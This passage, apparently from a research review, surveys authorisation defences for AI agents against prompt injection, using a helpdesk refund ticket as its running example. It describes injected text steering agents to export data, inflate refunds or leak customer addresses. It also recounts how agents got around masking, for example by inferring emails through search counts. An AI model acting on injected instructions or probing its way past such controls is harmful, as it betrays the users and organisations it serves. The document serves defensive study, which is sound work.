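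*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that capabilities alone cannot prevent this kind of leak. The proof applies to any monitor that ignores the content and amount of data sent, when the agent may write to a destination that an outsider can read. For example, if the agent may reply to a customer, the monitor has to treat a reply containing the customer list exactly like one containing a delivery date, because the two differ only in content and amount. The paper also proves that narrowing permissions stops other attacks, such as a sub-agent widening its own authority or sending data to an outside address it has no permission to use. It recommends combining capabilities with checks on content.

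AgentCap handles the problem partly by forbidding combinations of permissions. A deployer can declare that no session may have both access to the customer list and the right to message outsiders. That would block the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from doing both of the worker's jobs in one session. Suresh and Gao accept that narrow capabilities are not enough when an attacker can manipulate a call's arguments, so AgentCap also checks whether a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, comes from a trusted source.

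Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two public collections of tasks with injected instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either. Across all their tests, protected agents under attack completed their users' tasks at rates within 4.18 percentage points of those for unprotected agents. The result is encouraging for the combination but doesn't show how much the capabilities contributed. Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies for the benchmarks' tools themselves and ran each condition only once.

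### One narrow permission for each agent

To keep an agent from combining its capabilities wrongly, a deployer could give each agent only one. This works well in the accountant example. One agent answers the ticket without access to the customer list, and another sends the list without reading the ticket. The worker gets both jobs done, but this requires running two agents.

Ticket 4711 by itself is harder to divide, because whoever issues the refund needs to know which order the customer means and what went wrong, and some of that is in the ticket. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) has a quarantined agent read the untrusted text and pass its findings to a privileged agent in a restricted format. For the refund, the format might be an order number and a choice between "late" and "not late". A customer can't fit an instruction to export the customer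 list into either field.

The format is difficult to design, and the researchers needed considerable testing to settle on one for an agent that fixes software bugs. A format that is too strict discards information its designer didn't foresee. If the customer writes that his parcel came on time but broken, neither "late" nor "not late" describes the problem. Running at least two agents also adds overhead, which the researchers say may make the method impractical for some applications. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't prevent deception, since a quarantined agent can pass on a false statement in a valid format.

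Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, agree that separating agents in this way often reduces how many tasks they complete and requires a lot of engineering for each task. They use two nearly identical agents. An Explore Agent inspects untrusted material, while a Safe Agent carries out privileged actions using hints from its twin. Because the agents are so similar, the hints can be short. On two benchmarks, the pair prevented injection attacks while still completing most tasks, and did better than earlier designs that separate privileges. The length of the hints remains a compromise, since a longer hint can carry more useful detail but also more of an attacker's text.

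A single narrow permission still leaves its holder a choice. An agent that can only issue a refund of up to $12 on order 88 can still fall for attack C, and a smaller limit would also block the refund owed to an honest customer.

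## Checking every call against a policy the model cannot change

Narrow capabilities limit what an agent can reach, and separate code can also check each operation the model proposes. The idea goes back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who in 1975 listed eight principles for protecting information in computers. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes their principle of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, this means every call must pass through an enforcement point before it takes effect.

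An enforcement point should refuse by default and permit only the actions its policy lists. If the policy's author forgets a legitimate action, the agent fails at a task and somebody complains, whereas forgetting an entry in a list of forbidden actions may let an attack succeed without anyone noticing.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Deployers already choose which tools a model may propose. A shorter list of tools, like a narrower token, can stop attack A but not attack B, because attack B uses a tool the task requires.

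Most runtimes also check each call against the tool's schema, which states the type of each argument. The schema for a refund might require a number for the amount and a string of digits for the card. A refund of $900 to the attacker's card meets both requirements. Mellafe Zuvic argues that a runtime with only these checks leaves the authorisation decision to the model, because it permits any well-formed call.

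### What common frameworks do by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent loop and passes the model's calls to tools. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. LangChain looks up the tool the model named and runs it with the model's arguments, and LlamaIndex does much the same. Stripe's toolkit lets a deployer list permitted actions and restrict the key it uses, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. None of the three checks the model's arguments against a policy by default, though developers can add a check or a request for human approval.

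He then ran LangChain with a simulated shop and a fixed output in place of a model's. The output was a call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. A similar test of LlamaIndex had the same result. These tests show how the frameworks handle a bad call, while his separate sweep of 27 models measured how often models produce one. His finding about Stripe comes only from reading code, and he did not examine the company's remote MCP server, which may run further checks.

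Dantuluri and Sundi compared an overlapping group of systems against four threats: a misdirected agent, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification.

| System | Evidence | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Mellafe Zuvic read and ran it | No check on argument values |
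| LangGraph | Mellafe Zuvic read it; Dantuluri and Sundi ran it | No check on argument values; open to all four threats |
| LlamaIndex | Mellafe Zuvic read and ran it | No check on argument values |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Mellafe Zuvic read it | Limits on actions and keys, but no check on argument values |
| CrewAI, AutoGen | Dantuluri and Sundi read them | Open to all four threats |
| MCP authorisation | Dantuluri and Sundi read the specification | Partial protection against stolen tokens; open to the other three |

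MCP did better because its servers validate tokens outside the model and accept only tokens meant for them. The more detailed ratings are less certain, because Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP as having partial support for key rotation and revocation but none for audit in one table, and reverse those ratings in another.

None of these frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the missing check is less a bug than a task left to developers. Many developers evidently skip simpler tasks. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which over 40% offered tools without any authentication.

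### ScopeGate's five steps

Mellafe Zuvic also built an enforcement point called ScopeGate. It receives a tool's name, the proposed arguments and some trusted context from the runtime, and decides without using a model:

1. If the policy doesn't list the tool, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. If the policy restricts an argument, such as the destination account, the value must be on a list of permitted values.
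3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If the tool changes something and the policy requires an idempotency key, the runtime must have supplied one. The key identifies a request, so that the service can recognise a repeat.
5. ScopeGate allows a call that passes every step. If an error occurs at any point, it refuses.

The word "finite" in step 3 corrects a mistake in an earlier prototype, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. The prototype let through the special value NaN ("not a number") because every greater-than comparison with NaN is false.

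Suppose the helpdesk's policy omits the export tool and caps refunds at $50. Attack A fails at step 1 and attack B fails at step 3. Only step 2 could stop a variant of attack B that sends $12 to a stranger's card. That check is easy for a shop with one payout account, as in Mellafe Zuvic's tests, but a helpdesk would have to load the right card from its order records for each ticket. Attack C passes every step because a $12 refund is within the policy. Attack D also passes every step, because no list of permitted values can cover the free text of a reply.

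ScopeGate refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of attempted bypasses, which included misspelled tool names, invisible characters and malformed amounts. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 legitimate ones. ScopeGate refused all the unauthorised calls and allowed both legitimate ones.

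These results are good evidence that the code applies its policy correctly, but they can't show that a deployer will write the right policy. There is also little evidence on usefulness. ScopeGate allowed all ten calls in a test of legitimate requests, but if those ten were a random sample, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

The design depends on a rule that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. An injection that changes the account in a proposed call must not also be able to change the list that ScopeGate compares the account with. If the agent extracted a card number from ticket 4711 and the runtime added it to the list of permitted cards, the attacker's card would pass. Mellafe Zuvic applies the rule even to policies prepared in advance, and requires the policy to stay fixed throughout a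 conversation. The rule would also exclude a policy that a model drafts and a person reviews, which seems stricter than necessary if the reviewer reads it carefully.

### Cedar and Progent

Deployers can also write their own rules in a policy language. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, refuses a request unless at least one rule permits it, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides all permits. AWS offers a gateway that applies Cedar rules to every tool call that passes through it. According to AWS, deployers can first run the gateway in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them.

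AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example close to the refund ticket. Only a user named John may process refunds, and the rule includes this condition on the amount:

`context.input.amount < 500`

Cedar reads the amount from the model's proposed call, so this rule would stop attack B even if John had started the task.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, with rules about tool names and arguments. It applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of its task. A model writes the initial rules from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent gathers more information.

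Because a model proposes the changes, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to compare each new policy with the old one. It applies the change automatically only if

calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy

where ⊆ means that the old policy already allowed every call on the left. Anything else needs approval. Only 6% of changes in one set of tests did.

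On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another public benchmark, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. Shi and colleagues used an approver that accepted every expansion, so the results don't depend on users reviewing expansions carefully. However, Progent is not designed to stop attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as text that causes a shopping agent to favour one seller's product.

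### Where to put the check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for an enforcement point, from code next to the model to the service that holds the resource. A check near the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, for instance if a sub-agent calls a tool by another route. A check at the service is hard to bypass but may receive only a valid token and a request.

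A calendar invitation might tell an agent to email the user's salary details to an outsider. A gateway in front of the email service can detect that the recipient is external, but without information about the task it must either block all external email or let this message through. A check in the runtime can take into account that the user asked only for a summary of her meetings. This is a reason to use several layers of checks, although each one adds a policy that somebody has to maintain.

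### An owner's ceiling and a filtered reply

Attack D remains a problem for any check that can only allow or refuse a call. The agent has to look up customer records to do its job, and once another customer's address is in the model's context, the model may repeat it in a reply. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system that also controls what enters the context. Their employer, Redpanda Data, has a production version, but they tested a simplified version, which they released.

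OBPE uses two policies. The party responsible for a data source writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do there. An agent policy can then restrict one particular agent further. A call goes through these steps:

1. The platform identifies the agent without relying on anything in the call, so the agent cannot choose a more generous policy.
2. A connector translates the call into an action, a resource and named fields.
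3. OBPE applies both policies and denies the call, permits it or holds it for an outside decision. Only the owner policy can make a call eligible, and either policy can block it.
4. If the call may proceed, OBPE can narrow it, for example by adding a condition to a search. It then sends the call on with a credential the agent never sees.
5. When the reply arrives, OBPE removes forbidden records and fields, masks sensitive values and searches the remaining text for patterns such as passwords. Only the result reaches the model.

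The two policies combine like this:

search conditions = owner's conditions AND agent's conditions

record limit = min(owner's limit, agent's limit)

visible fields = owner's fields ∩ agent's fields

Each operation can only remove something, so the order of the rules does not matter and an agent policy can never exceed the owner's ceiling. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties under conditions that include every call and reply passing through OBPE. They make a weaker claim for the pattern search, which may miss a secret written in an unexpected form.

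For ticket 4711, the owner policy could limit the agent to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket. The agent would then have no other customer's address to disclose, whatever instructions the ticket contained.

### A test with 3,621 trials

Millstone and colleagues wrote 71 tasks for simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests. They combined four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) with different protections to make 17 conditions, and ran every task three times in each:

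71 × 17 × 3 = 3,621 trials

In the main comparison, every agent had a prompt with six rules for handling data, and half also had OBPE. The researchers counted a "trace failure" if protected data entered the model's context, if the final answer contained an exact protected value, or if a forbidden change took effect. A task counted as safe and useful if the agent did the permitted work without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact in paraphrase. The model Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had completed their tasks and whether they had revealed protected facts this way.

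| Outcome | No rules, no OBPE | Rules in the prompt | Rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt made agents more discreet in their answers but hardly changed what they read. Having a second model review the answers didn't solve this either. In a separate comparison using Claude Sonnet, agents with a reviewer still had a trace failure in 58.6% of trials, because the reviewer acted only after the tools had returned data or made changes.

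The raw figures somewhat overstate OBPE's effect, because the tasks came from 35 scenarios and some supplied many more than others. When each scenario is weighted equally, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points, or 19.1 when GPT-5 was the judge.

Correct refusals could explain most of the fall in fulfilled tasks from 79.1% to 60.9%, depending on how often the other agents had completed the tasks that OBPE was meant to stop. OBPE was supposed to deny the requested operation in ten tasks and hold it in two, but the scoring treated that operation as work to complete. Agents with OBPE therefore fulfilled none of these twelve tasks, which make up 17% of the set. OBPE still hindered agents somewhat in the 54 tasks where it was meant to alter a request or reply, since they fulfilled only 71.7% of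 them. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

Another comparison, again with Claude Sonnet, added OBPE's protections one at a time. Controls on calls and whole records prevented trace failures in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%, masking values and restricting writes to 88.6%, and searching the text for patterns to 100%. In these tasks, checking calls alone would have missed many of the failures, because permitted calls often returned records containing secrets.

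Millstone and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 attack the agents over several turns in 20 of the tasks. These attacks caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without OBPE and in 2 of 227 with it. The attacker didn't know how OBPE worked and didn't attack its connectors, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

### What still leaked

In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that OBPE had kept from it. The agent had worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Some agents included the address while explaining why they would not reveal it.

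In another trial, an agent learned about a masked email field by searching on it. It asked how many records contained "@partner" and got two, then tried "yara" and "singh" and got one each. OBPE hid the field in the replies, but the simulated service still used it to count matches. Coarser counts or a limit on the number of searches might help, though the researchers tested neither. Forbidding every search on a hidden field would also disable some of the owner's rules, which may need that field to select records.

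OBPE also needs a description of each reply's structure to identify which field to remove. Millstone and colleagues cite a survey of 1,856 tools on 100 popular MCP servers, in which only 234 declared the format of their output. For the rest, a developer would have to change the server or write and maintain a description of its replies.

A fault in the simulated services broadened some searches or lost their ordering after OBPE had added its conditions. It affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Leaving these out changed the reduction in trace failures only slightly, to 40.5 points, but a similar fault in a real connector could expose records that the policy excludes.

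### Writing the policy

All of these systems enforce a policy as written, which may differ from what its writer meant. In AWS's refund example, refunds are meant to be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless and errs on the safe side, but it occurs in a single condition in the vendor's own documentation, and a company may need hundreds of rules.

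Software can find some policy errors. Cedar's analysis tools detect rules that conflict or have no effect, and Progent checks its rules for type errors and overlapping conditions. In 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* still described hand-written Progent policies as error-prone. No tool can determine whether a consistent policy matches what the organisation wants.

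A policy also protects only the parts of a call that its rules check. In a small test, *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found that a rule blocked every prohibited action it covered but missed sensitive data in the body of a request, because it checked only the address. A helpdesk rule that restricts who receives a reply would miss attack D for the same reason.

Even a correct rule may be too loose for the task at hand. Suppose the worker asks for a refund of $100 and the ticket leads the agent to propose $499. AWS's example rule permits it. A ceiling of $100 would stop this attack but would also block larger refunds that the worker needs to make on other days. Any fixed ceiling leaves an attacker this much room:

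possible excess = highest permitted refund − refund the worker asked for

Only a limit that comes from the worker's request can eliminate the excess, so Progent and some other designs derive a policy from each task.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

An enforcement point that checks each call separately would approve the same $12 refund repeatedly, as would a service that checks macaroons. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls the general problem a "cumulative sum violation". In its example, a purchasing agent makes three $90 purchases in a day, each within the single-purchase limit but together over the daily limit.

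*Agent Control Protocol* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 requests from one agent, each valid by itself. An enforcement point without memory approved all 500. A version that used the same scoring and thresholds but also kept a record of earlier requests approved only two. According to the paper, the first result follows from the design and would hold for Cedar too. But the second version would treat an honest agent with 500 identical requests the same way, so the deployer has to choose limits that suit the agent's normal work.

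For money, the extra rule is simple:

refunds already made + proposed refund ≤ limit for the period

Applying a shared refund limit is harder because the enforcement point must identify which refunds belong together, even if a customer uses several accounts or the agent works in several sessions. It must also handle simultaneous calls one at a time, or two refunds could both pass before either is added to the total. A shared limit could also let an attacker block refunds for honest customers by using it up with false claims early in the day.

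Some systems already keep such records. Millstone and colleagues mention Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that can use earlier events and totals over a period. Their released version of OBPE has no such rule, but Redpanda's production version does.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a check that keeps more than totals. It records earlier events, including which files the agent copied and who it gave access to, and compares each proposed call with that record. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". A deployer can treat "unknown" as a reason to stop.

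Information is harder to limit than money because it has no obvious unit. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that is allowed to read a user's calendar, location, email and contacts. By combining them, it may infer a relationship that none of them discloses alone. Database researchers similarly showed in the 1970s that a series of harmless-looking statistical queries could reveal one person's record. The agent that searched for "yara" and "singh" used much the same method.

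Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and rated ten families of mechanisms on whether they could limit this kind of accumulation to what a task requires. Two families, information-flow rules and tokens that record an action's history, offered partial help, and the other eight offered none. This was the only requirement in the review for which no family offered more than partial help. The ratings are the reviewers' own judgements and cover only the work they included. The reviewers conclude that the problem needs a new way of reasoning about whole sequences of actions, because improving the check on each call would not solve it. They suggest that deployers look for any two permitted tools that could together disclose more than the task requires, and ask whether anything limits that combination. They think most deployers could not currently say that anything does.

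## Deriving permission from the user's task

A fixed ceiling can permit more than the refund the worker asked for, so several designs turn her instruction into a permission before the agent acts on it. They differ mainly in how much of the instruction the permission includes. Some specify only the tools the task requires, while others also specify the amounts, the recipients and the conditions under which the agent may act at all.

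### A scope for "transfer $100 to Bob"

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a user who wants her agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Under OAuth, the bank can only ask her whether the agent may use the transfer tool. Her instruction specifies an amount and a recipient, but the scope she grants covers every operation the tool can perform.

The bank could define narrower scopes, such as one for transfers of up to $500. But each argument multiplies the number of scopes. With 200 possible recipients and 50 bands of amounts, the bank would need

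200 × 50 = 10,000 scopes

and a scope for paying Bob between $100 and $110 would still let an attacker add $10.

The bank could instead ask the user to confirm every call with its arguments. Sharma and colleagues think users can't realistically check a stream of such calls and will switch on automatic approval. In their set of 100 test tasks, 44 need at least three calls and 26 need at least five.

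### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth has had a partial solution since 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter that carries a structured description of the access a client wants. It can express a transfer of 45 euros to a named merchant, which they say an ordinary scope can't. For the refund on order 88, the request might contain this object:

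```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-88",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_amount": "12.00",
  "destination": "original_card"
}
```

The helpdesk decides what a "refund" object may contain and what each field means. The authorisation server uses the object to ask for the worker's consent, which the server and the helpdesk's API then enforce. The server must reject an object with an unknown field, so a client that misspells "max_amount" gets an error rather than an unlimited permission.

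An object permits every combination of the values in its lists. A client that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" can read and write both, even if it only needs to read contacts and write photos. There is also no standard way to compare two objects, since "write" may include "read" in one API but not in another. A general-purpose program therefore can't check that an agent has passed on a narrower permission than it received.

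As with other tokens tied to a call's arguments, this stops attack B only if the worker's software requests the object before the agent reads ticket 4711. If the request comes later and contains the $900, the worker would at least see that amount on the consent screen.

Sharma and colleagues point out that the client must know each value when it requests permission. When a user asks her agent to pay a quarter of her credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the agent looks up the balance. The client could request permission for up to $500, but if the balance is $1,200, an attacker could add $200 to the $300 she wanted to pay. The client could instead look up the balance first and request exactly $300, but the user would then have to check the calculation, and a longer task would interrupt her repeatedly.

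### How PAuth works

Sharma and colleagues propose Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), in which the user approves a task once and each server works out which calls the task implies. In their main example, a user tells her agent to check her Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from her Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent can't change it. A proxy sends the text to Citi and Chase, along with the schemas of both servers' tools.
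2. Each server's own language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program may contain tool calls, arithmetic, conditions and a few list functions, but no loops. If the result breaks these rules, the server retries up to twice and then authorises nothing.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine each call the server might receive. The researchers call the result an NL slice, where NL stands for natural language. The server never runs the program itself.
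4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi's slice includes this call, so Citi returns the balance in an "envelope", which contains the value, the expression that produced it and Citi's signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to make the payment, and the proxy attaches Citi's envelope. Chase checks the signature, puts the balance into its own slice and compares the result with the call.
6. If they match, Chase makes the payment. If not, it asks the user about that specific payment.

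In simplified form, Chase's slice looks like this:

```
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

Citi reports a balance of $1,200. This is more than $1,000, so a payment is due:

$1,200 ÷ 4 = $300

Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If an injection leads the agent to request $301, or to send $300 to John's account, Chase asks the user whether she wants that payment. If the balance were $800, the condition would fail and Chase would ask her about any payment. The agent can't get a larger payment through by inventing a higher balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

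Envelopes also work for longer chains of calls. In one shopping task, the user wants the cheapest item in a shop, provided it costs no more than $80. Her request doesn't state the amount to pay, so the bank's slice takes it from the shop's signed cart total. The slice also requires signed evidence that the item was within budget and that the agent had added it to the cart.

For ticket 4711, the helpdesk might derive a rule that allows a $12 refund to the card that paid for the order if the courier's record shows a late delivery. PAuth would then query the calls in attacks A, B and C. But an envelope only shows which server returned a value. If the rule relied on a delivery date that the customer had typed into a form, he could enter a false date, the helpdesk would sign it, and the refund would go through.

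PAuth handles free text less well. When a value depends on a model's judgement, the slice contains a placeholder that no actual value can match. A reply drafted by the agent is such a value, so the worker would have to approve every reply. To stop attack D, she would have to notice the other customer's address herself.

Repeated calls may also pass the check, as they can with macaroons. The researchers intend a permission to end with its task, but the check they describe doesn't mark a rule as used, so a second $300 payment would also match the rule.

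### The AuthBench results

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench from the AgentDojo benchmark. It has 100 ordinary tasks involving banking, Slack messages, travel, office work and shopping, plus 634 adversarial calls. The researchers made the adversarial calls by replaying a correct run of each task and then sending further calls, in which they changed a sensitive argument such as the amount or recipient, used a tool the task didn't need, or tried to skip a condition. Since they issued the calls directly, the results don't depend on how well a model resists injection.

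PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls on two agent platforms. A call counted as blocked if the server asked the user about it, so a careless user could still have let one through.

The perfect score on ordinary tasks was for instructions the researchers had made more precise. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to invite a new colleague to Slack and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in a message from Bob. AuthBench's refined version gives her name, email address and the two channels. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks needed further approval.

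The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than they may seem, because once a server has a correct slice, ordinary code compares each call with it, and a call with a different amount can't match. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the server's model translates the task correctly. GPT-4.1 translated all 100 refined tasks correctly, and two of the researchers checked every slice by hand. If these tasks were a random sample of clearly worded ones, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Three other models also made no errors on the parts of the benchmark they attempted.

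Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each server has to do its own translation.

### What PAuth has to trust

PAuth depends on a genuine user interface, encrypted connections, a model at each server that translates tasks correctly, servers that report their own data truthfully, and a user who carefully reviews every task before submitting it. It doesn't require a trusted agent or proxy.

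Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors are mostly harmless because PAuth refers any call that no rule permits to the user. A wrong rule will usually block a correct call, and it would match an attacker's account number only by coincidence. This argument is convincing for attacks, but less so for mistakes that the agent's and server's models share. If both models interpret "next Friday" as the wrong date, the agent will request a booking for that date and the server's rule will permit it.

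The user's review matters most when the agent helps to write the task. If a user wants to send a report to the third email address in a file, PAuth would normally flag the message, because the address isn't in the task. To avoid this, the agent can read the file first, put the address into the task text and highlight it for the user to confirm. But anyone who can edit the file can influence the text that defines the permission, so the user has to notice if the address is wrong.

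Sending the full text of the task to every connected server also reduces the user's privacy. If a user asked her agent to pay a bill and write to her doctor, her bank would learn about both requests.

Websites can adopt PAuth at different times. An organisation can place a trusted proxy in front of a site that supports only OAuth. The proxy makes the same checks and holds the OAuth tokens, so security depends on it.

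### Choosing tools with a language model

Other systems derive less exact permissions from the task. In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), the authorisation server decides whether the task requires each tool the agent requests. A trusted proxy records the user's instruction before passing it on, so the agent can't misreport it. The server's model then makes a yes-or-no decision by comparing the instruction with the requested tool's name and description.

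No suitable test data existed, so the researchers created a dataset called ASTRA from the tools of 12 public MCP servers. It pairs each task with tools it needs and tools it doesn't. Using GPT-4o, they got these results on their test set:

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Approved tools that the task needed | Needed tools that the server approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 93% | 99% |
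| 2 | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 81% | 57% |

An agent usually needs all of its tools to finish a task. If the server approves each needed tool independently with probability 0.57, the chance that it refuses at least one of three is

1 − 0.57³ ≈ 0.81

El Helou and colleagues report a similar figure of 0.78 for three-tool tasks. The model did better on an existing dataset whose tasks list their steps more explicitly, approving 86% of the needed tools when a task required three. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But the researchers chose the unneeded tools at random, whereas an attacker would choose one that seems relevant to the task.

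*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, which combines this kind of matching with macaroons so that agents can narrow the chosen scopes further when passing them on.

### Calculating the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use a language model to plan the task but not to choose its scopes. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the least powerful set of scopes that covers them:

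minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s)

Here x(s) is 1 if the solver selects scope s and 0 otherwise, and each planned call needs at least one selected scope that permits it. A scope's weight is the number of API methods it permits. The problem isn't trivial because several scopes often permit the same method, as they do for 24 of the 37 methods in Google Calendar.

MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't have yet. The user can approve them once, for the current session, or permanently. If an email causes the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for permission to delete messages. MiniScope checks each later call against the scopes the user has approved.

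Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Proprietary language models given the same task chose the minimal scopes in only 70–83% of cases, and open-weight models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to an agent's running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the user to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

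The solver also found excessive permissions in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, offered only read-only functions but requested scopes that permitted 50 methods, including deleting email, when scopes for 32 methods would have been enough.

The "minimal" set depends on what the solver minimises. Two scopes may permit the same number of methods even if only one allows deletion, so counting methods gives no reason to prefer the safer one. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope researchers don't discuss whether their solution is unique. They do let developers choose a different quantity to minimise.

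MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that changes the arguments of a call within an approved scope. Zhu and colleagues accept this limitation because they expect that asking about individual recipients or files would overwhelm users.

### Writing a policy for each task

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) present Conseca, which has a model write rules for a call's arguments too. The model sees the user's request and some context that the developer trusts, such as email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks each call against the rules.

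In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy allows the agent to send email from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting email. It doesn't restrict the body of the message, so the agent could still send confidential information to the wrong colleague.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared Conseca with simpler policies on 20 office tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro:

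| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked the inappropriate action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Forbid only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Forbid all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The inappropriate action was forwarding emails about security vulnerabilities, as a planted email requested. The last column is only an early indication because it comes from one planted email in a small prototype. Conseca probably completed fewer tasks than the unrestricted agent because it denied steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent couldn't find another way.

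*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes a way around such policies. An agent under an attacker's influence could predict what the policy allows and propose a series of calls that are each harmless alone but harmful together. The prototype checks only one call at a time. Even so, Google Cloud now uses the design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

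The four systems would handle the refund ticket differently, assuming that each derives the permission correctly:

| System | A: export the customer list | B: refund $900 | C: false claim of lateness | D: another customer's address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-to-scope matching | Refuses | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| MiniScope | Asks the worker | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Conseca | Refuses | Refuses | Allows | Allows |
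| PAuth | Asks the worker | Asks the worker | Asks the worker, if the rule uses the courier's record | Asks the worker about every reply |

### Authorisation and access control

Sharma and colleagues think PAuth and policy systems such as Cedar serve different purposes. They use "access control" to mean general limits that don't depend on the task, such as a maximum of $500 per payment, and "authorisation" to mean what an agent may do for one user on one task.

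The two kinds of limit do come from different people and can't replace each other. If the worker asks for a $900 refund and the company allows at most $500, the task permits the refund but the company doesn't. An agent should make a call only if it satisfies both:

permitted calls = calls the organisation allows ∩ calls the task implies

The distinction is less useful for classifying systems. Sharma and colleagues count Progent as access control because, they say, people write its policies in advance. But Progent can have a model write its first rules from the user's request, and Conseca writes a new policy for every task. Both then check arguments at an enforcement point, as PAuth does. PAuth differs mainly in how closely it follows the task and in having each server derive the rules itself.

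Researchers also use the terms differently. Surapani and colleagues use "authorisation" for any decision about what a party may do, which would include the company's $500 limit. Deployers can compare products better by asking who sets each limit and whether it changes with the task.

### Whether an injection can corrupt the permission too

A permission written by a model may seem no safer than a call written by one, since one injection could corrupt both. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes model-written permissions from ScopeGate.

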